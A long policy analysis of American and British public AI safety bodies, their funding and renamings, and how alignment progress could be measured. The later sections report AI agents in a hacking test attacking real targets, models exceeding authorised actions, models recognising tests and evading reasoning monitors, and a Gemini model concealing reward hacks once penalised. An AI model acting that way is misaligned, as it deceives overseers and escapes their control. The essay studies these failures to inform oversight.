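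Secrecy affected everything else about the project. Its leaders deliberately kept Congress uninformed, and the early money came from funds that Roosevelt could spend as he chose. The cost rose from an estimated $400 million to $2 billion without public debate. Scientists had started the work because they feared a German bomb, and the American bomb was meant to deter Germany from using one. By the end, officials mostly assumed they would use the bomb, and the target had become Japan. Some of the project's scientists tried to discuss this change, but nobody in power took them seriously.

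The Manhattan Project, which people cite as the great success, also had goal drift and a fivefold cost overrun. It still produced the bomb because neither problem stopped the engineering. A safety project would be more vulnerable to goal drift, since its whole value depends on keeping its original purpose. If it became a project to build powerful AI before anyone else, it could succeed technically and make the danger worse.

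Wellerstein allows for another Manhattan Project if the threat is comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb. The foundation thinks AI is at least that dangerous, so they disagree more about AI than about history.

Gibbons points out that officials have used the comparison for the opposite purpose. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Gibbons finds nuclear comparisons useful for showing how dangerous it is to leave huge decisions to single individuals. But the harms differ, because a nuclear weapon kills people when someone launches it, while a released AI model does harm later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons wants to give the government more time to deal with such threats, whereas a crash program is designed to work with very little time.

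### One center, three names

In November 2023, President Biden's administration announced the AI Safety Institute, which became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The government's one binding rule, from a separate executive order, required companies that trained very large models to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

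On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science." Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in AI while keeping the systems secure. FedScoop, which covers government technology, noted that the center's main job seemed largely unchanged.

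In the fall of 2026, the center was given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government," a phrase that also appears in NIST's earlier *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*. The center is supposed to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It also has to track how the United States compares with foreign competitors, look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments.

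The words "safety" and "alignment" do not appear in the mandate, so the center's stated purpose has moved from safety toward security and competition. Lutnick openly dropped the old name and the old promise, so this isn't quite goal drift. The newly elected administration was entitled to change the goal. But anyone who supported the center in 2023 because they worried about AI systems escaping control will not find that risk in its official duties.

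The center's latest change of name probably means very little, because the order behind it applied to the whole government and didn't single out the center. On September 29, President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. The Foundation for American Innovation has also adopted it. *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (Hammond) explains that AI is an umbrella term that includes spam filters, while the foundation now works on persistent agents that outperform human experts in several ways.

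The center's work has stayed closer to safety than its mandate has. In October 2026 it helped write *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The guide covers incidents in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and gets around its operators' limits in the process. These are, in effect, alignment failures. The guide's ten voluntary practices include checking that monitoring systems are themselves secure, making sure an agent is contained before letting it resume work, and notifying the government.

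### The center in 2026

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no explanation for Fall's resignation. The head of NIST has been serving as acting director.

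Companies have nevertheless kept cooperating. In 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A lab might want this because government testing reassures customers, or because it prefers a friendly testing center to a regulator. People who want strict testing are asking for the same thing, so OpenAI's support isn't evidence that the center has become lenient.

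A bigger concern is that the center has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models perform. In August, Congress began asking why. The most recent assessment on the center's page is of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The center still publishes guidance on how companies should test models. It is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about how to measure "uplift," meaning how much more people can do with an AI system's help than without it.

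The center's silence may have an innocent explanation. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, moved part of the testing into classified channels. It has the NSA's director decide which models are so capable at hacking that they need special treatment. Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before letting other trusted partners use them. The NSA is the natural agency to judge hacking, and the center's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations. The center, a tiny office with no permanent director, might also have fallen behind. But the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, and until someone explains the silence, it will look as though officials are holding back findings that would embarrass companies.

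Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had also recently asked people at the center to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a more detailed account by the news site The Information that three senior officials were to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

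The government's explanation, given by a White House official, is that it had trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes its decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. Each account favors the official's own side, but the two are compatible.

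Critics worry that the White House will change or tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is possible, and the center's $10 million in funding has a lot of room to grow. But access to the White House doesn't guarantee its attention. The National Cancer Act gave its advisers a direct line to the president, and the White House still lost their resolution about cigarettes.

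Nobody has shown that the White House altered a test result, so this does not yet amount to political capture. The new arrangement makes capture easier, because officials who would want good news now supervise the people who might report problems. It also makes capture harder to detect, because the center no longer publishes the reports where outsiders might have noticed it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

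Trump announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on the same day that he changed the government's vocabulary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for working with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" and later called the accord "morally binding," which presumably means it isn't legally binding. As of November, the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises.

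Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's AI policy. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). None of the task force's four leaders made a career in AI research. They are Clayton; Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary; Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had earlier picked to run the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, whom Trump had earlier picked to run the federal personnel office.

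The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this began a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. The window closes in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's outside science advisers, which will cover three areas:

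- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other research with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

The last area is the closest the administration has come to asking about alignment. Four months is enough time to summarize existing research on it, but not to learn anything new.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to a White House account. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches and other trouble. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility." The accord is voluntary, so it isn't clear what they could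 do about a company that ignored them.

The administration may go further in trusting the companies. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the accord covers six frontier developers and that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organization for safety and security standards. The Virus Cancer Program illustrates the risk of relying on companies in this way, since its contractors helped to review their own work.

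There is a decent argument for letting the industry write its own standards. The companies know their models better than anyone in government does, and a center with $10 million can't write the standards for them. Self-regulation can work if a public agency checks the results and can punish companies that cheat. Without such an agency, this plan would be the clearest case of political capture in American AI policy, because companies would be setting the standards they must meet. So far, the plan is only an option available to Clayton.

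Even some of the existing arrangements are hard to judge from outside. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures and that lawmakers were attacking its strategy as "ad-hoc." The government may have good reasons to hide the details of its defenses, but secrecy can also limit oversight. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept it secret from most of Congress, so most lawmakers had no chance to object when its purpose changed.

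### Money for the center and money for AI

On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law. The bill would make it much harder for a commerce secretary to abolish or remake the center. It would also rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Obernolte considered this "insufficient" for all the center's duties under the bill and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required." He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center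 could hire.

This was more honest than the approach to the synthetic fuels program, whose budget grew from $2 billion to $88 billion before anyone had done much analysis. But the center still needs to pay its staff while Congress works out the right amount, and an authorization only permits spending. Congress would have to provide the money in a separate vote.

The bill had evidently not become law by late November, because the center was still using the name it received in the fall. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also included the idea in a broader draft that would override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws is much more controversial than creating a testing center, so combining the two may slow the center down.

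The government has found money more easily for using AI than for testing it. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the Department of Energy's laboratories to speed up science with AI. The mission had no defined budget at first. In July 2026, Kratsios told the House science committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

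| Program | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing center | Up to $10 million a year | Approved for 2026 |
| The same, under the House bill | $20 million a year | Passed in committee |
| The same, under Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| Genesis Mission | $5 billion | Pledged in July 2026 |

The Genesis pledge is 500 times the center's annual budget, though this exaggerates the difference if the $5 billion covers several years. The programs also do different work, since testing models requires some skilled people and computing time, while the Genesis money is for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities across many fields. A fair budget for the center would be far below $5 billion but, judging by Obernolte's figure, well above $10 million.

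The Genesis Mission's stated aim is "the premier AI for science ecosystem in the world." Making AI safe was never part of that aim, so the mission isn't an example of goal drift. NIST, the center's parent, joined in August but is running its two projects through separate centers for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). So there is no sign that the mission has taken staff or money from safety testing.

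Political capture is a more realistic worry. The administration has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than panels of scientists, choose which research proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have criticized it. Kratsios defends the rule by arguing that fewer grants now go to groundbreaking ideas. He may be right about the grants, since expert panels tend to be cautious. But these panels are also a large part of why congressmen have had little success steering medical research grants, and without them Genesis would be an attractive target for political steering.

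Kratsios said the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, in a year when total federal research funding is set to fall. The White House can therefore find billions of dollars in existing budgets when it wants to pay for an AI program, so a shortage of money can't explain why the center gets $10 million.

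## Public AI safety work in Britain, 2023 to 2026

Britain's AI testing body has far more money than the American center and has changed its name more often. It began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its head. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In February 2025, under a Labour government, it became the AI Security Institute.

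### What changed with the name

Only the last of these changes substantially changed the institute's remit. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and kept its work on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

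The AI Security Institute did more work on alignment after its name changed, although the new name could easily have meant less, since a model that ignores its developers' intentions isn't a security threat in the usual sense. In July 2025 it started a research fund for what it called "one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time," according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The institute still lists alignment among its research areas, whereas the American center's mandate doesn't mention it.

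The 2025 change in the institute's focus wasn't goal drift, because the government announced it openly and the institute kept studying the most serious risks. It was still a loss for people worried about AI systems that discriminate.

The institute has had steady political support. The government pledged it £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered up to £145,000 a year, about half of it an allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. That is high pay for the British government, but a senior researcher at a frontier lab can earn several times as much.

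### Safeguarded AI

Another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was already paying for safety research. ARIA funds research with a high risk of failure, and has put £59 million into a program called Safeguarded AI. The program originally aimed to give mathematical guarantees that an AI system is safe.

Suppose an AI system is going to run part of the electricity grid. Researchers write a "world model," a mathematical description of how the grid behaves, and a specification of what the system must achieve, such as keeping the chance of a major blackout below one in a million each year. The AI system then has to supply a control program and a proof certificate, an argument that the program will meet the specification in any grid that behaves as the model describes. Checking a certificate is much easier than writing one, so an ordinary computer program can do it and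 nobody has to trust the AI.

If this worked, it would answer part of David Parnas's objection to missile defense software, because a proof covers every situation in the model, not only those somebody has tested. But a proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. Engineers can describe electricity grids fairly accurately, but nobody knows how to write a world model for an AI assistant that talks to millions of people.

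ARIA has since dropped the program's large machine learning project, which was meant to train specialized AI systems to write the models and proofs. It probably did so because general-purpose models became so good at mathematics and programming that a specialized system was no longer worth building. ARIA's *Funded projects* now describes the aim as using "fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems." The program is taking applications for work on cybersecurity. ARIA has marked several of the program's early theory projects as closed, including "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety," although this may only mean that they finished.

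Dropping the specialized AI was sensible, because ARIA would have been paying for a worse version of something it could buy. The new aim is harder to judge. Software without exploitable bugs would protect hospitals and power stations from human and AI hackers, and AI-assisted attacks are increasing. But a proof that a power station's software is correct would only let people use that software without knowing whether the AI that wrote it is aligned; it wouldn't show that the AI is aligned.

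That is useful, and it may be as much as formal proof can offer for now. But ARIA's program set out to make powerful AI safe, and it has moved toward using AI to make other things safe while keeping the same name. This is mild goal drift that followed from a reasonable decision. To ARIA's credit, it states the new aim openly on its page.

### The Alignment Project

The institute's own fund, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with £15 million. Amazon Web Services offered free computing, and the other partners included Anthropic, Canada's AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and ARIA. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called the money a meaningful addition to the field, which suggests that the field had little funding.

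Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. The fund was open to disciplines from computer science to cognitive science, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). The institute hoped that people who had never worked on alignment would bring methods from their own fields. Companies working on alignment could also seek investment through the project. The fund's advisers include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

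In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft joined as partners, and the institute announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund eventually grew to about £30 million.

Spreading £30 million over 60 projects is a good design for a science that isn't ready. If most of the projects fail, the few that succeed may still justify the cost, as refrigerators and windows did for American energy research. No single project is big enough to become hard to cancel. But the fund can't pay for many large experiments this way, which is one reason the people running it soon wanted something bigger.

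### Resolution

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and two members of its alignment team helped found a nonprofit called Resolution, originally named Sequent. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. The nonprofit's founding statement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, set a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and announced that more of the institute's alignment researchers would join.

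A month later Resolution had a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The whole grant is worth roughly £120 million, four times as much as the Alignment Project.

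It isn't clear whether Irving has formally left the institute. The founding statement listed him as "Chief Scientist at UK AISI," without the "ex-" it put before his earlier employers. But Resolution's research directors will report to him, which would be very hard to combine with a full-time government job.

The founders' reasons for independence concern AI labs, not the government. They considered joining a lab, which would have given them access to models, but decided against it for two reasons. First, if their research turns up only obstacles, they expect it to be easier to say so loudly from outside a lab ("We might need to yell"). Second, they think safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few ideas because urgent work on current models draws in everyone.

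They wanted a large new organization because small theory groups have not yet affected how labs train their biggest models. A large organization can also afford the security that labs may demand before sharing unreleased models, and enough computing to have AI do much of the research. A government department would struggle to match Resolution's speed of funding and its salaries. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, and Resolution pays well above academic and nonprofit norms.

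Resolution's researchers want reasons to believe that a system will be safe before anyone trains it. One method they are studying is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. They hope that a system that lies will lose to an opponent that can point out the lie. They would like to prove that, given enough data and training time, training in this way makes unsafe behavior tolerably rare. They expect any proof to rely on simplifying assumptions that real neural networks don't meet, and would then try to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

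They write that they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed on its own, so they are trying many at once. This is fairly strong evidence that the science isn't ready, because they ran the government's alignment research and have strong reasons to sound hopeful to funders.

Resolution is probably good news for the field as a whole, but it is a loss for the institute. The government gathered a team of alignment researchers, and a richer organization hired several of them within about a year of the fund's launch. This is not among the six failures in the Seawater Mission, because the older missions rarely competed with anyone who could pay so much more. The institute then lost another senior technical leader from full-time work. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that the institute's chief technology officer was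 stepping back at the end of September for personal reasons but staying on as vice-chair.

### The October 2026 Budget

The government has found money for AI safety more easily than people. On October 28, the chancellor, John Healey, presented a Budget with more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had set out the details four days earlier, including the sums below, which it listed under AI security.

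| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million, on top of its existing funding | Testing, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Surveillance and treatments for dangerous pathogens |
| Vulnerability center | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
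| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to defend against hackers |

These come to £415 million, and the institute gets a little under a third. Most of the rest pays for using AI to defend against hackers and diseases. This is sensible spending, but it wouldn't help much if a developer lost control of its own model. The remainder of the £700 million includes £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. Spending on alignment is a very small fraction of the headline figure, since alignment is only one part of the institute's work.

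The extra £120 million is still a substantial increase for the institute. It is equal to about half of what the 2025 Spending Review pledged, and it came from a different chancellor. The institute has now kept its funding under three prime ministers from two parties, which none of the American AI safety bodies could rely on.

### Testing by permission

Developers show the institute their unreleased models voluntarily, and its public funding does not entitle it to see them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that in September 2026 the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. An American official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies." The White House also wanted to secure its own systems before allies received the models.

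Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. In October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news and interpreted the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening toward international safety work.

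The interruption was short, and the institute had done nothing to cause it. But it showed that the institute depends on the American government as well as on the companies. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company.

Parliament could pass a law requiring developers to submit their models. Developers might then release their models late in Britain, or not at all, and the American government might object. The institute could also concentrate on open models, which anyone can download and test. It has found that two leading Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so if it tested only open models, it would learn about new dangers months after they appeared.

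### Gifts from the companies

The companies also give British researchers computing. On October 14, 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, pledged computing worth $50 million a year for five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) named university projects led by Oxford and University College London, along with Imperial College London, as recipients. The yearly amount is more than half the AI Security Institute's budget. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is contributing.

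Nvidia's gift seems the less worrying of the two, because the universities don't judge whether Nvidia's chips are safe. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) shows fairly clearly that the gift is also a way to get researchers used to Nvidia's products, since the company delivers it through its own British cloud partners. The main danger is that the universities will favor projects that need a lot of computing over ones that need a lot of thought.

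The model credits create a more awkward relationship, because one part of the government will rely on OpenAI and Anthropic to run a prominent new laboratory while another part tests those companies' models for danger. Officials could see that a harsh report might be inconvenient even if neither company made a threat. The credits also probably cost the companies less than £200 million to provide, since that is presumably what they would charge customers.

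The government could instead buy the credits, or run open models on rented computers. The laboratory would cost up to three times as much or use slightly older models, but nobody would owe the companies a favor. Only the developer can provide early access to unreleased models, so it makes sense for the institute to accept that dependence and for the government to avoid adding others that it could pay to avoid.

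Nobody has shown that the institute has softened a finding to please a company, and some risk of capture is worth accepting if the alternative is not seeing the models at all. As a simple precaution, the institute could publish its terms of access to each model and list any findings a developer asked it to leave out.

### The institute's record

In October the political magazine The House examined whether the institute was still fit for purpose. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but described it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

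The first argument for the institute is its willingness to publish. It reports on named models, which the American center has mostly stopped doing, and its researchers published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*. It has also been open about its own mistakes. On July 28, 2026, its security team discovered that AI agents in a hacking test had targeted real people and organizations on the internet. The agents had done this in 10 of 122 runs. The institute published its *Incident Report* a week later.

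The same incident also counts against the institute. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters to find out what they could do. That is a legitimate reason, but a body that advises others on containing AI should have contained its own test. The institute stopped the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had already acted.

The AI Security Institute's most important publication so far may be *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). In it, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told Burnham on November 29 that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them." According to The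 Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems.

Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by one of the members who questioned him, quotes Burnham calling the institute "a global asset." Getting a warning to the head of government and having him act on it within a day is an achievement.

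The letter also provides some evidence against capture, but it is weak. The letter told the prime minister that the companies might be building something nobody could control. But Burnham told the committee that the leading labs, including Anthropic, had themselves been saying that governments needed to intervene, so the institute was not contradicting the companies it depends on. It would be stronger evidence if the institute found a particular model too dangerous to release just as the developer was about to start selling it.

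After three years and hundreds of millions of pounds in pledges, the institute is reporting that the problem has got worse. It would be a little unfair to criticise the institute for this, since its job was mainly to understand the risks and it can't order a company to slow down. But its finding does mean that good testing has not been enough to make AI safe, and the directors don't seem to think otherwise.

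Burnham responded to the letter with four principles, which Britain will take into its G20 presidency in 2027. The core principle, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that humans should always keep control of AI. Another is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks, perhaps by working inside the labs. Britain could give its own institute the right to make these checks without waiting for the G20, at least for companies that operate in the country, but for now the institute has to ask companies for access.

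## What an alignment program could measure

Britain's AI Security Institute has an extra £120 million to spend, and sooner or later a minister will ask what the money bought. The minister will mostly want to know whether people can stay in control of the most powerful AI systems, including future ones. No yearly figure can settle that. Critics of the War on Cancer could check five-year survival against the number of deaths, but an alignment program can't count disasters that haven't happened. It would have to report other measures, and each of the obvious ones can improve in a year when AI gets no safer.

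### Papers, grants and models tested

Papers and grants are the easiest to count. Google (2025) lists "300+" research papers on responsibility and safety among its "responsible AI outcomes." But a paper makes AI safer only if somebody uses it, and an agency can count a grant as soon as it awards it. Britain's Alignment Project could report 60 grants in February 2026, before the winners had done the work. An agency could also double its number of grants by halving the size of each one.

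The number of models tested is a better figure, because someone has to look at a model to test it. But some tests are much deeper than others. In the fall of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, published two reviews of different parts of the same Anthropic document. An annual report would count each as one review, though the second went deeper. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal version of the document and describes itself as "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it made no redactions. For the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published two weeks later, the company handed over extensive private data, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic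 had redacted anything.

A count of models also leaves out how companies use them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Assessing four companies in a year may be more informative than testing forty models, even though it looks like less work.

A test can only detect what someone thought to look for. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which could help a model hide something. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

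### Test scores

In September 2026 OpenAI reported results from a test it had built of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. The test was inspired by an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while the new GPT-6 Astra never did.

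This is real evidence of improvement, at least in situations like the ones in the test. But a model that never fails a test can still have a failure rate above zero. If it passes a number of independent runs without a single failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of runs:

300 runs without a failure: rate below about 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

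At a 1% failure rate, agents that carried out a million such tasks a day would fail 10,000 times daily. The 1% limit holds only if the daily work resembles the test. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

It also clarified which tests it had constructed after training the model, because a lab can unintentionally train a model to pass a test it already has. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Models can also cheat during a test, as NIST has warned. For example, a model might look up an answer that the tester wanted it to work out.

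Other safety benchmarks measure capability. A model that knows more facts will score higher on a truthfulness test made up of factual questions, even if it is no more willing to admit a mistake. An agency could check for this by comparing safety scores with general capability across many models. If the correlation were 0.9, capability would account for 81% of the variation in the safety scores (0.9 squared), and the agency would mostly be reporting the labs' ordinary progress as its own. The test could still be useful, since more capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes, but higher scores on it would be a bad reason to give the agency more money.

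Tests of dangerous abilities are reassuring only while models fail them. Once models can complete every task on a hacking test, it no longer shows how much more dangerous the next model could be.

### Models that recognize tests

*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often tell when researchers were testing it. The problem has grown since then. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But according to its system card, the new model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A similar score is weaker evidence of alignment when the model is more aware of the test.

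A simple calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose that half of all models behave well everywhere, and the other half behave well only when they recognize a test. An agency gives a model 20 tests, and it passes all of them. A bad model does this only if it recognizes every test, so:

chance that a bad model passes = (share of tests it recognizes)²⁰

| Share of tests a bad model recognizes | Chance that it passes all 20 | Chance that a model that passed is bad |
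|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | Almost zero |
| 90% | 12% | 11% |
| 99% | 82% | 45% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the agency has learned nothing from the 20 tests. The real share of bad models may be far below half, but the calculation also favors the testers by treating each test as a separate chance to fool the model. If all 20 tests have the same giveaway, such as an implausible company name, a model that detects it once will probably detect it every time.

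A model that recognizes a test may have nothing to hide and may behave exactly the same way afterward, but the test can't show this. David Parnas worried that nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test missile defense software. AI testers can stage quite realistic situations, but they have to keep the model from noticing that it is being tested.

Test awareness is also hard to measure. OpenAI tracks "verbalized metagaming," in which a model writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. If this becomes rarer, the model may be thinking about its grade less, or only writing about it less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

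### The Gemini 4 Argon example

Google has published an unusually clear case of a safety metric improving while the behavior it was meant to track got worse. The behavior was reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut, such as altering the check on its work instead of doing the work. Models often discuss these shortcuts in their written reasoning, so people can catch them by reading it.

In Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for what happened:

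- words about hacking in the reasoning became 61% less frequent
- signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%
- the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

Suppose that the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
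| Taken silently | 112 | 459 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |

The number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop in wording therefore exaggerated even the change in what the model disclosed. It probably still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but more briefly.

An agency that tracked only the first figure would have announced a 61% fall in open discussion of cheating, and headlines would have reported this as a 61% fall in cheating. The agency might well have recommended the penalty to every other lab. But someone reading the model's reasoning would have caught 89% of its shortcuts at the start and only 64% at the end, so the agency would have been promoting a practice that weakened oversight. This could have happened without anyone lying because, as Goodhart's law predicts, the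 model's wording was a good guide to cheating only until training penalized it.

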